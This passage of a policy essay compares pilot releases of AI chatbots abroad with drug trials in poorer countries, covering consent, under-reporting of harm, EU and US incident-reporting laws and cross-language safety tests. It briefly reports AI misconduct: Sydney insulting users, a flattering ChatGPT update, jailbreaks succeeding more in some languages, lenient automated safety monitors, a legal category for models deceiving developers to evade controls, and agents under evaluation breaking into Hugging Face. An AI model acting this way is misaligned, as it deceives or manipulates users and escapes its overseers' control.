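- They depend on an authority in an EU country. A European company that tries out a hiring tool in Nairobi has no such authority to ask. The FDA, by contrast, at least asked Pfizer for evidence that a committee in Nigeria had reviewed its trial.

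Lawmakers postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, but Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter of the Act and apply from August 2, 2026. The rules for testing a hiring tool therefore start before most of the rules for selling one. Until December 2027, a company can put such a tool on the market without meeting the high-risk requirements, so it has little reason to ask permission for a test, and the testing rules may have little practical effect.

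### What users can decide, and what they can't

Three parts of trial consent would transfer to AI fairly easily. The first is notice. Since many trial participants can't name a single risk after a long consent conversation, an AI notice should be short. It could say that the system is new, what the company is still trying to find out, and how to report harm. The second is exit. Users should be able to leave a test and take their data with them as far as is technically possible. The third is refusal without penalty. The company would keep the previous version available for the length of the test, on both free and paid plans. A company without enough computing power to run two versions for a few weeks could start with a smaller group.

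None of this establishes whether the risk is reasonable. In a properly run trial, an ethics committee decides that before anyone is asked to consent, so nobody can consent to a trial the committee considers too dangerous. Consent can then work tolerably well even if half the participants don't understand randomisation, because the committee also protects them. AI users usually have no such committee, so clicking "I agree" has to serve as both consent and risk review.

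A public body would therefore have to decide about serious risks that users can't judge for themselves, risks to people who never use the system, and tests on children. It would probably need to review a companion chatbot for teenagers, for example. Companies could rightly object that reviewing every new feature would needlessly delay harmless ones, such as a cheaper subscription or a group chat.

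Involving a public body doesn't guarantee real consent either. In Andhra Pradesh, the official who told the wardens to sign worked for the state government, which was running the project with PATH. So whoever approves an AI model's release shouldn't also be responsible for making it succeed.

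## Who notices and reports the harm?

In a drug trial, doctors ask participants at every visit whether anything has gone wrong, and there are deadlines for passing on the answer. Someone harmed by a chatbot has to notice the harm, connect it with the chatbot and find somebody to tell. Reports get lost in both systems, and more seem to get lost in poorer countries. Missing reports matter most for rare harms, because a company can run a pilot with tens of thousands of users, hear no complaints and still learn very little about such harms.

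### From the patient to the regulator

Suppose a woman in a trial of a heart drug goes into hospital with liver failure. The doctor who runs the trial locally, called the investigator, must record this and tell the sponsor, within 24 hours under EU rules. The sponsor then decides whether the event was unexpected, meaning the trial's documents don't list it as a known effect, and whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. If both are true, American and European rules give the sponsor seven days to report a death or life-threatening event to the regulator, and 15 days to report other serious events.

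| Step | Time allowed | How the event can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patient to investigator | None fixed. Often the next visit | She goes to another hospital, or can't afford the journey back to the clinic |
| Investigator to sponsor | 24 hours in the EU | The doctor takes the event for a symptom of her illness and doesn't record it |
| Sponsor to regulator | 7 or 15 days | The sponsor decides that the drug was not the cause |
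| Investigator or sponsor to ethics committee | Varies by country | The committee files the report and does nothing |
| Sponsor to the public | Varies by country | The published article leaves the event out |

There is evidence of losses at the last two steps. Ooi and colleagues describe ethics committees in poorer countries whose members had conflicts of interest or too little training. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies comparing published and unpublished versions of medical research. In the median comparison, 95 per cent of unpublished documents contained information on adverse events, but only 46 per cent of published ones did.

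The sponsor's decision about the cause is probably the step most likely to go wrong, because one case is rarely enough to establish it. In 1993, American government doctors gave fialuridine, an experimental hepatitis drug, to 15 patients. Seven developed severe liver damage, and five of them died. An FDA review concluded that doctors in earlier trials had seen signs of the same toxicity, including some deaths, and had attributed them to the patients' illness or other causes. Some people with hepatitis can be expected to develop liver failure, so each explanation looked reasonable on its own.

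Sending the regulator everything creates a different problem, because an official who receives thousands of urgent safety reports a year can easily miss the one that matters. Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016), who worked at the FDA, examined 160 such reports that sponsors of cancer trials had sent the agency and found that only 22 were useful. Comparing the groups in a trial, as a data monitoring board does, is a much better way to detect harm.

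### Deaths in Indian trials

India's health ministry told the Supreme Court in 2013 that 2,644 people had died during trials of new drugs between January 2005 and June 2012. About 57,000 people had enrolled, so nearly one in 20 died. The ministry attributed 80 of the deaths, or 3 per cent, to the trials, along with 506 of the 11,972 other serious adverse events.

The drugs almost certainly did not kill everyone counted in the larger number, though newspapers and campaigners often quoted it as if they had. Many of the trials enrolled patients with cancer or heart disease, a good number of whom would have died under any treatment. The smaller number is also unreliable, because for most of the period the investigator and the sponsor made the first judgement about the cause of death. The investigator was paid to run the trial, and the sponsor hoped to sell the drug. In 2013 India gave the final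 decision to its regulator, with advice from independent experts.

Even an honest investigator could have reached too low a figure. Suppose 1,000 gravely ill patients in a trial take a new drug and 1,000 take the standard one, and 120 people die in the first group and 100 in the second. A doctor could plausibly blame the disease for each of the 220 deaths, and the official count of deaths due to the trial would be zero. Comparing the groups suggests about 20 extra deaths, although in groups of this size a gap of 20 could still be chance. Finding out how many of the 2,644 people died because of a drug would require the number of deaths in each group of each trial, which the ministry's totals don't include.

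### Side effects that nobody reports

Once a drug is on sale, most patients taking it have no investigator monitoring them. Regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has done harm. Many countries require companies to pass on the reports they receive, but this doesn't capture harms that nobody reports. A public AI release is closer to this arrangement than to a trial, since nobody sees the users at regular visits.

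The standard estimate of how many drug side effects go unreported comes from *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). The review covered 37 studies from 12 countries and compared side effects counted by a more thorough method with those reported to the authorities. In the median study, 94 per cent of side effects had gone unreported. The median was still 85 per cent in studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, so the missing reports were not only of mild reactions that doctors might reasonably skip.

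Newer work suggests that the reporting rate depends heavily on the event. Miller and colleagues (2020) estimated that the main American reporting system for vaccines captured between 13 and 76 per cent of cases of anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. Anaphylaxis usually starts within minutes of the injection, so a nurse is unlikely to miss the connection. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that appears days or weeks later, the range was 12 to 64 per cent. Harm from a chatbot may build up over months of conversation, which would make its cause at least as hard to recognise as that of the nerve disorder.

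Few of these studies come from poor countries, where reporting systems are weaker. The World Health Organization's programme for drug monitoring collects reports from around the world in its VigiBase database. Ampadu, Hoekman and colleagues (2016) found that African countries had sent 103,499 reports by September 2015, or 0.88 per cent of the total, though Africa had about 16 per cent of the world's people. Aagaard, Strandell and colleagues (2012) found that low-income countries sent between 0 and 21 reports per million inhabitants per year, while high-income countries sent between 3 and 613.

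Part of this gap is real, because people who can't get a medicine can't suffer its side effects. Many African countries had also joined the programme only recently. But it is hard to believe that Africans had only a twentieth of the side effects expected for their population, especially as many were taking HIV, malaria and tuberculosis drugs, which can cause serious ones.

### How much does silence prove?

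Suppose a company tries out a chatbot on n users, each with the same small chance p of coming to serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if nobody is harmed, the risk could still be above zero. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the value of p at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harm. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a large n gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a pilot of 50,000 users with no cases of serious harm, the company can be fairly confident that the risk is below 3 in 50,000, or 6 in 100,000.

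That is not very reassuring for a product with a large market. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would affect 1,000 people if 100 million used the product. A pilot of 50,000 users would produce 0.5 cases on average, with a 61 per cent chance (e^(−0.5)) of producing none. The company would need about 300,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one case.

All this assumes that the company hears about every case. If it hears about only a share r of cases, the rate of reports is p × r, so the company needs 1/r times as many users. The table applies this to the same harm.

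| Share of cases reported | Chance that 50,000 users produce no report | Upper limit on the rate after no report | Users needed for a 95% chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 6 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 78% | 12 in 100,000 | 600,000 |
| 5% | 98% | 120 in 100,000 | 6 million |

In the last row, which is close to Hazell and Shakir's median for drugs, the pilot would almost certainly produce no reports whether or not the harm existed. A lack of reports from a weak reporting system is therefore poor evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer initially thinks it equally likely that the chatbot never causes this harm and that it harms one user in 100,000. Then 50,000 users try it and no harm is reported. If every case would have been reported, she should lower her estimate that the chatbot is harmful from 50 per cent to 38. If only one case in 20 would have been reported, she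 should lower it to 49. If users had no way to complain, she should stay at 50.

Even honest, well-run trials would probably have missed the liver failure later linked to Trovan, the antibiotic that Pfizer tested in Kano. About 7,000 patients took it in trials before its American approval, and none had liver failure. By the rule of three, the risk could still have been as high as one in 2,300. By June 1999, after about 2.5 million patients had received Trovan, the FDA had 14 reports of acute liver failure that it strongly associated with the drug. If those were all the cases, the rate was about one in 180,000, and the trials had a 96 per cent chance of missing it. If doctors had reported only 15 per cent of the cases, the rate was about one in 27,000, and the trials still had a 77 per cent chance of missing it.

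The rule's assumptions favour the company. The risk is likely to be concentrated in a few people, such as teenagers with an eating disorder, and a pilot that includes none of them provides no evidence about their risk. The harm may also depend on how people use the product. Sydney misbehaved mostly in long conversations, which made up only about 1 per cent of conversations on Bing. At that rate, 50,000 conversations would include about 500 long ones. If none of those went wrong, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above 0.6 per cent in long conversations.

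The rule also assumes that the harm never happens without the product. That is reasonable for an insult from a chatbot but not for a suicide. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so four or five deaths would be expected among 50,000 users even if the chatbot had no effect. If a chatbot raised the rate from nine to ten per 100,000, then by a standard calculation researchers would need to follow about 15 million users and 15 million similar non-users for a year to have a good chance of detecting the increase. A country-sized pilot could not detect it by waiting for complaints.

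### What AI companies have to report

Until recently, AI companies had no specific duty to report harm from general-purpose models. The European Union and several American states have now created one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published a voluntary common format for incident reports.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does harm in a third country count? |
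|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay". Under the voluntary code, 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the widest harms | The authority where the incident occurred, or in some cases the AI Office | Mostly no |
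| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Apparently yes |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Apparently yes, if the model has a link to New York |
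| OECD common framework | Any AI incident, or a hazard that could have become one | None | Nobody in particular | Yes |

The EU defines a serious incident fairly broadly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists the outcomes that count, including death, serious harm to a person's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An outcome counts even if the AI system led to it only indirectly, so one user's suicide could qualify.

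For general-purpose models, the detailed deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice. According to CSIS, companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to someone's health, rights or property. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The code also requires signatories to look for incidents in the news and in research papers, and to give users a clear way to report them. A clear way to report incidents would have helped in India in 2022, when a user had to describe Sydney's behaviour on a general support forum. Companies that haven't signed can comply with the Act in another way, according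 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and need only report incidents without undue delay.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. It applies from August 2, 2026, but there may be little to report under it yet, because this summer's amendments to the Act postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and list their makers' duties.

The duty to report under Article 73 also starts late. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* explains that the company must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. In a drug trial, the doctor records the harm before anyone judges its cause, but here the company judges the cause before any outsider hears of the harm. If it decides there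 was no link, it has nothing to report. The Indian figures were so hard to trust because they depended on the same judgement, and here there is less of a record for anyone to check.

The American laws have a much higher threshold. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
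- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.
- The developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

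Only the last of these can be a near miss, in which nobody has yet been hurt. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that amendments had narrowed some of the others to events that actually caused harm. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users in 60 different towns, the developer could also argue that these were not a "single incident" and that it had no duty to report any of them. California passed a separate law on companion chatbots in 2025, but its main requirement from July 2027 is an annual count of how often a chatbot referred users to crisis services.

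New York copied California's definitions but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that period begins when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so putting off a final decision doesn't extend the deadline. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Both states limit the duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. CSIS counted only three models that independent estimates put above that threshold in May 2026, though developers rarely publish how much computing they used.

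### If the user is in Nairobi

None of these laws was written with users in weakly regulated countries in mind. CSIS observes that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent" from the process that produced them. Whether the laws cover those users anyway depends on their wording.

Suppose a chatbot contributes to the death of one user in Nairobi, and the company also sells it in Paris and San Francisco. Neither California's law nor New York's restricts where the harm must occur. New York's covers any model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's lacks even that limit and was framed to reach beyond the state's borders. But a single death of this kind doesn't meet either law's threshold. It would meet the EU's, but Article 55 doesn't specify where an incident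 has to happen, and the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents deals only with Article 73. A cautious company would report the death, but a less cautious one could argue that the European law protects only people in Europe.

The answer is usually clearer for a high-risk system. Article 73 sends the report to the authorities of the member state "where that incident occurred" (European Commission, *Article 73*), and Kenya is not a member state. There may be an exception for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which this summer's amendments put under the AI Office's supervision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the office will receive the incident reports for these systems. The new provision, published on EUR-Lex, requires the companies to report "any serious incidents" and carries over paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73, but not paragraph 1, which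 mentions where the incident occurred. The drafters probably only wanted to change who receives the reports, but one could read the omission as extending the duty to the whole world, and a court might have to decide.

Even if the company did report the death, Kenya might never find out. No rule in the table requires anyone to tell the government of the country where the harm happened. California's emergency office may share reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, a list that leaves out foreign governments. New York's office may, but doesn't have to, pass them to "other governmental entities", which might include Kenya's. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. In a drug trial, by contrast, the sponsor normally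 has to report to the authorities of the country where the patient lives as well as to those it hopes will approve the drug.

A Kenyan could try to report the death herself. Both states must set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, and neither requires the person reporting to live there. But the offices must review reports from developers, while they can choose whether to review those from the public.

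### Public incident databases

Without official records, researchers mostly rely on public databases, which volunteers and organisations compile largely from news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, Wei and Zhou (2022) examined 150 of its incidents from 2010 to 2021. They placed 89 in the United States, China or the United Kingdom, and classed another 40 as global, such as gender bias in a widely used language tool. All other countries combined accounted for the remaining 21.

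Wei and Zhou point out that the three leading countries are also where most AI companies are. This probably explains some of the skew, since in those years a self-driving car was far more likely to hit someone in Arizona than in Lagos. Some of it must also come from how the database is built. An incident enters it only if a journalist or researcher writes about it and someone submits the story, which is much more likely if the story is in English. The study also predates the use of chatbots by hundreds of millions of people. Using the database to argue that AI does little harm in Africa would repeat the mistake of reading VigiBase as a measure of side effects.

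### What the logs show

AI developers have a record of nearly every exposure, which no drug company has ever had. OpenAI can search what ChatGPT said to a user and when, whereas Pfizer couldn't watch Trovan act on a patient's liver. This avoids much of the reporting problem, because the company doesn't need anyone to complain.

Searching conversations for warning signs also makes a change in risk easier to detect, because these signs are far more common than deaths. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15 per cent of its users each week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, that was more than a million people. A pilot of 50,000 would include about 75 such users every week. If a new model raised that number to 100, the company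 would have good reason to suspect within days that something had changed, without waiting for reports. It could run the same search in Kenya as in California, provided the software recognises distress as well in Swahili as in English.

These signs don't show whether the chatbot harmed anyone. OpenAI's figure includes people who were suicidal before they opened the chatbot and people whom it may have helped. The log ends when the user closes the window, and the company doesn't normally learn whether she then called a friend, took the wrong dose of a medicine or lost her savings. The logs also don't record what happens to outsiders, such as a father who loses his money to a scammer using a cloned voice. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with their own copies. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps no record.

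To find out what happened to users after their conversations, researchers would need to link the conversations to hospital or death records, as they sometimes do for drugs. This would seriously intrude on privacy. It would also be hardest in the countries that most need it, because many poor countries record a medical cause for only a minority of deaths.

A log is also useless if nobody acts on it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents found the conversations on his phone after his death. They could sue in the company's home state and ask a court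 to order it to hand over its records. A family in Kano or Khammam would find it much harder to get logs from a company in San Francisco.

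## Does a test in one country show that a system is safe in another?

A test in one country shows that a system is safe in another only if the factors that affect the risk are similar in both, or if researchers can measure the differences and adjust for them. Statisticians call a result that carries over transportable. Drug regulators have worried about transportability for decades, because a medicine's effects can vary with patients' genes, diets and medical care. A chatbot's safety can also vary between countries, because people use it in different languages and ask it about different laws.

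### Adjusting for a different population

Suppose a company tries out a chatbot abroad and then wants to predict how many people it would harm at home. The pilot shows that teenagers are at much greater risk than adults, and the home market has more teenagers.

| | Harmed per 100,000 users | Share of users in the pilot country | Share of users at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 2 | 95% | 75% |
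| Teenagers | 30 | 5% | 25% |

The company calculates the overall rate by multiplying each group's rate by its share of users and adding the results. This gives 3.4 per 100,000 in the pilot country (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30) and 9 per 100,000 at home (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 30). If the company applied the pilot's overall rate to 10 million users at home, it would expect 340 people to be harmed, when the true number would be about 900.

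Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P₂(y | do(x)) = Σ P₁(y | do(x), z) × P₂(z)

Here y is the harm, do(x) means that everyone gets the product, and z is the group a person belongs to. P₁ is the probability in the place where the test was run, P₂ is the probability in the place the company wants to know about, and the sum runs over all the groups. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average.

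The adjustment is easy to calculate but hard to justify, because it assumes that a teenager at home faces the same risk as a teenager in the pilot country. That assumption is less plausible if the company groups people by a trait that is only correlated with the real cause of the risk. For example, Indians who write to a chatbot in English probably have more schooling than the average Indian, whereas most Americans write in English whatever their schooling. If education affects the risk, a company that adjusted for language would be treating nearly all Americans as if they were well-educated Indians.

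The formula also fails if the product changes which group people are in. Suppose heavy users are at greater risk than light ones, and the chatbot turns some lonely people into heavy users. The company would then need to know how many heavy users its home country will have after the launch, which it can't observe beforehand.

*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for applying drug results from one country to another. Researchers must measure every factor that changes the effect and differs between the two populations. Every relevant group must have had some chance of being in the study, and the treatment must be the same in both places. A pilot open only to adults fails the second condition for teenagers and gives the company no data on them.

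Even a pilot that admits teenagers may include too few of them. With the figures in the table, a pilot of 50,000 would include 2,500 teenagers, with a 47 per cent chance that none came to harm. If no teenager was harmed, the company could use the rule of three to exclude only rates above 120 per 100,000, four times the true rate. Choosing the pilot's users at random wouldn't solve the problem either. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* points out that a random sample represents the population it comes from, and that researchers still need information on what changes the effect elsewhere.

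### The TOPCAT trial

A heart-failure trial called TOPCAT shows that results can differ greatly between regions, even under the same protocol. Between 2006 and 2012, it enrolled 3,445 people in six countries and randomly assigned them to the drug spironolactone or a placebo. The main outcome was death from cardiovascular disease, a cardiac arrest that the patient survived, or a hospital stay for heart failure. Overall, the rate was 11 per cent lower on spironolactone, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The investigators then compared the results by region.

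| | United States, Canada, Brazil and Argentina | Russia and Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,767 | 1,678 |
| Main outcome per 100 patients per year, on placebo | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Main outcome per 100 patients per year, on spironolactone | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| Estimated effect of the drug (95% confidence interval) | 18% lower risk (2 to 31% lower) | 10% higher risk (21% lower to 51% higher) |
| Had stopped the study medication at 8 months, according to trial records | 21.7% | 7.3% |

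The drug can't explain the difference between the two placebo groups. Judging by how they qualified for the trial, patients in Russia and Georgia should have been at higher risk than those in the Americas. About 89 per cent of them had qualified through a recent hospital stay for heart failure, compared with 55 per cent in the Americas. In the Americas, patients who qualified that way did worse than those who qualified through a blood test. Yet on placebo, patients in Russia and Georgia had the main outcome less than a fifth as often as those in the Americas. Blood tests that became available later in the trial suggested that the patients in Russia and Georgia had mild heart failure or none.

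The side effects also differed. Spironolactone can raise potassium in the blood, which can dangerously disturb the heartbeat. In the Americas, 25.2 per cent of patients on the drug developed high potassium, compared with 8.9 per cent on placebo. In Russia and Georgia the drug had no significant effect on potassium, even though patients there appeared to take their tablets more reliably, according to the trial's records.

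de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues, in *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, tested stored blood for canrenone, a substance the body makes from spironolactone. They could not detect any in 30 per cent of the Russian participants, compared with 3 per cent of those from the United States and Canada. According to BMJ, these were people who had said at their 12-month visit that they were taking the drug, 66 in Russia and 76 in North America. The finding therefore rests on about 20 Russians and two North Americans. It strongly suggests that many Russian participants had not taken the drug, but it doesn't reveal why.

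Missed tablets probably don't explain the whole difference between the regions. If spironolactone cuts the risk by 18 per cent and 30 per cent of patients don't take it, the risk should still fall by about 13 per cent. But the results from Russia and Georgia are too imprecise to rule out a fall of that size. The investigators compared the regions only after seeing the overall result, and the drug's effect on the main outcome did not differ significantly between them. TOPCAT therefore doesn't establish that the drug works in the Americas.

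The potassium figures are more worrying for anyone who relies on a test abroad. If the sponsor had run the whole trial in Russia and Georgia, it might have concluded that spironolactone hardly affects potassium in such patients. Adjusting for regional differences in age and diabetes would not have corrected the error if it arose because people hadn't taken the tablets. An AI company can check usage more easily, since its logs record how much each account uses a chatbot.

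### Bridging studies and multi-regional trials

Drug regulators used to ask companies to repeat many of their trials in each new region. In 1998 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, proposed a cheaper approach in its E5 guideline. The European edition, the European Medicines Agency's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), advises regulators to accept good foreign data and ask only for the extra data they need to judge whether the results apply to their own population.

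If there is doubt, the company runs a bridging study, a smaller study in the new region that allows the regulator to extrapolate from the foreign results. How much it must do depends on the drug and the region:

- If the drug is unlikely to act differently in different populations and medical practice is similar, the company may not need a bridging study.
- If the populations differ in ways that could matter, but doctors in the new region know similar drugs and practise in a similar way, a short study of something like blood pressure may be enough.
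- If medical practice differs or the type of drug is unfamiliar, the company will usually have to run a controlled trial.

For serious side effects that occur in around 1 per cent of patients, E5 suggests a study of about 300 people, the same number the rule of three would give. It also lists "a concern about differences in reporting adverse events" abroad as a possible reason for a separate safety study. So a regulator needn't treat a low number of side effects reported abroad as evidence that a drug is safe.

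A later guideline, E17, published by the European Medicines Agency as *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials* (2017), covers trials that run in several regions at once under one protocol. It advises sponsors to decide in advance how many patients to recruit in each region, so that they can check whether the drug works similarly everywhere. It also advises them to train staff in the same procedures and watch for regional differences in how many patients drop out or report side effects. The guideline treats region as a stand-in for other factors, many of them unknown. TOPCAT came before E17 but had a similar design, which is how its investigators discovered the regional difference. Its single protocol still couldn't guarantee that patients in every country had the same disease or took their tablets.

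Recruitment can also differ from the plan. *Representation from India in multinational, interventional, phase 2 or 3 trials* (Mendiratta, Vaswani and Saberwal, 2023) examined 62 completed trials in India's registry. In seven of them, at least 60 per cent of the participants were Indian. For three trials, the registry listed a planned Indian share of between 12 and 18 per cent and a final share of 100 per cent. Some of these figures may be clerical errors, since the registry contains many. If they are right, those three trials provided no evidence about any other country.

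### Differences between languages and laws

Most countries don't require a bridging study before a company launches a chatbot there, but researchers have begun to collect the kind of evidence such a study would provide. Early results suggested that models were less safe in languages with less training text. *S-Eval* (2024) found this pattern in several languages, though commercial models were more consistent across languages than freely downloadable ones.

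AI safety institutes and other government bodies have since tested models together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exercise, with results first released in June 2025, in which participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open-weight models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). People who knew each language then judged whether the responses were acceptable.

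Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were also weaker in Mandarin and Japanese, so the problem was not confined to languages with little training text. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the safeguards. In Swahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

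A gap of this size can matter more than it seems. If 90 per cent of a model's answers were acceptable in English and 80 per cent in Swahili, the share of unacceptable answers would be twice as high in Swahili. Vij and colleagues treat their results as only indicative, because they ran most tests once, had few reviewers per language and used some prompts that made little sense outside the culture they came from. The two models are also old now, and neither was at the frontier.

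The institutes' next exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found no consistent pattern in safety across nine languages. Only one of the two models did better in English. Some failures came from translation or faulty tools, so the test was probably too crude to detect a modest difference.

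Its findings about monitoring are more useful. Two other models rated whether the agents had behaved safely, and their ratings differed from human reviewers' ratings in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the language and the model doing the rating. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and the models usually gave more lenient ratings than people did. A company that relies on software to search its logs for harm may therefore miss more harm in India or Kenya than in the United States, and conclude that its pilot went well.

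Language is only part of the difference between countries. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely accessible models which articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law covered particular matters. She asked every question in both English and Arabic, and the models could answer that they were unsure or that no such article existed.

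When she asked them to name an article, the models got 94 to 100 per cent of the European questions right. On the Saudi law they gave a false citation 60 to 77 per cent of the time, usually a real article about something else. Asking in English didn't help. The models gave 91 per cent of the false citations a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1. Limits on free use cut the experiment short at 372 of 720 planned answers, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the small sample. The models had to answer from memory, so a paid model with web search might do much better.

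A company that tested these models in Arabic on European law would have found them reliable and badly overestimated their usefulness to a compliance officer in Riyadh. This is the same mistake as adjusting for language when education is what matters. Alrajeh thinks the difference really comes from how much text about each law was in the training data. A company could check for this directly by testing the models on each country's laws.

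### What this means for a pilot abroad

A company that tries out a chatbot abroad may miss harms that matter at home. Indian users are unlikely to ask about American health insurance, so a pilot in India would not reveal whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice about it. A pilot can also make a chatbot seem worse than it would be at home. If the chatbot knows Indian law less well than American law, its legal advice would be worse in the pilot than in the United States.

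The pilot's users may get a less safe product than people in the company's home country would. If the company has built and checked its safeguards mainly in English, a user who writes in Telugu has weaker protection, and the company's software is less likely to detect problems. The company could reduce this risk by limiting the pilot to English, but in India that would probably leave it with unusually well-educated users, whose experience might not apply to other people.

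Some faults carry over from one country to another. Sydney insulted users in India and the United States in much the same way, probably because long conversations confused the model wherever they took place. E5 distinguishes drugs that are sensitive to differences between populations from drugs that aren't, and a similar distinction would be useful for faults in AI models. A model that can write working malicious code can do so in any country, whereas the right advice for a suicidal user depends on which crisis services exist nearby. The company could test for malicious code once and check the crisis advice in every country. But it can sort faults this way only if it already understands them, and Microsoft understood Sydney's only after the American launch.

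### Where the comparison with drugs fails

An approved drug normally stays the same, and its maker usually needs a regulator's permission to change it in any important way, but AI companies change their models often. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. A careful test a month earlier, in any country, would not have detected that fault. Adamson and colleagues' condition that the treatment be the same in both places may therefore not be met, even if the two populations are identical. Researchers have the same difficulty. Two of the models that Alrajeh first chose became unavailable before her main experiment began.

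But an AI company can repeat its tests much more cheaply than a drug company can. Once it has a good set of prompts in Swahili, it can run them on every new version within hours, while a bridging study of a drug may take months or years. The expensive part is paying Swahili speakers to check the answers, which is still necessary because automated judges make so many mistakes.

AI systems also cross national borders more easily than drugs do. A company can block users by location, but people can disguise where they are. Many people in mainland China do this to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer there. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can't limit the release to one country.

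Even if only people in the pilot country get access, people elsewhere can be harmed. Suppose one in 10,000 of the pilot's 50,000 users is a professional scammer. Those five people could use the chatbot to write convincing messages to thousands of victims in any country. The victims aren't users, so they don't appear in the group rates that go into the transport formula. Drugs can also harm outsiders, as when overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that spread across borders, but that harm is unintentional and takes much longer.

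Releasing a model in only one country is therefore a poor way to contain misuse. Fewer people might misuse the model, but they are selected by where they live, and they can still harm people in other countries. Trusted access at least limits use to people the company has reason to trust. Neither approach helps when a model causes harm before anyone outside the company has it, as happened in July 2026 when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

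## Did common rules and stricter host countries make trials safer?

Common rules have made it easier for drug regulators to accept trial data from abroad, but there is little evidence that they made trials safer for participants. Inspectors visit few trial sites, usually after participants have finished. Host countries have had more visible effects by using their own powers. India once refused to let foreign companies test drugs there first, and Guinea-Bissau stopped an American-funded trial on newborns in 2026.

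### How foreign trials become American evidence

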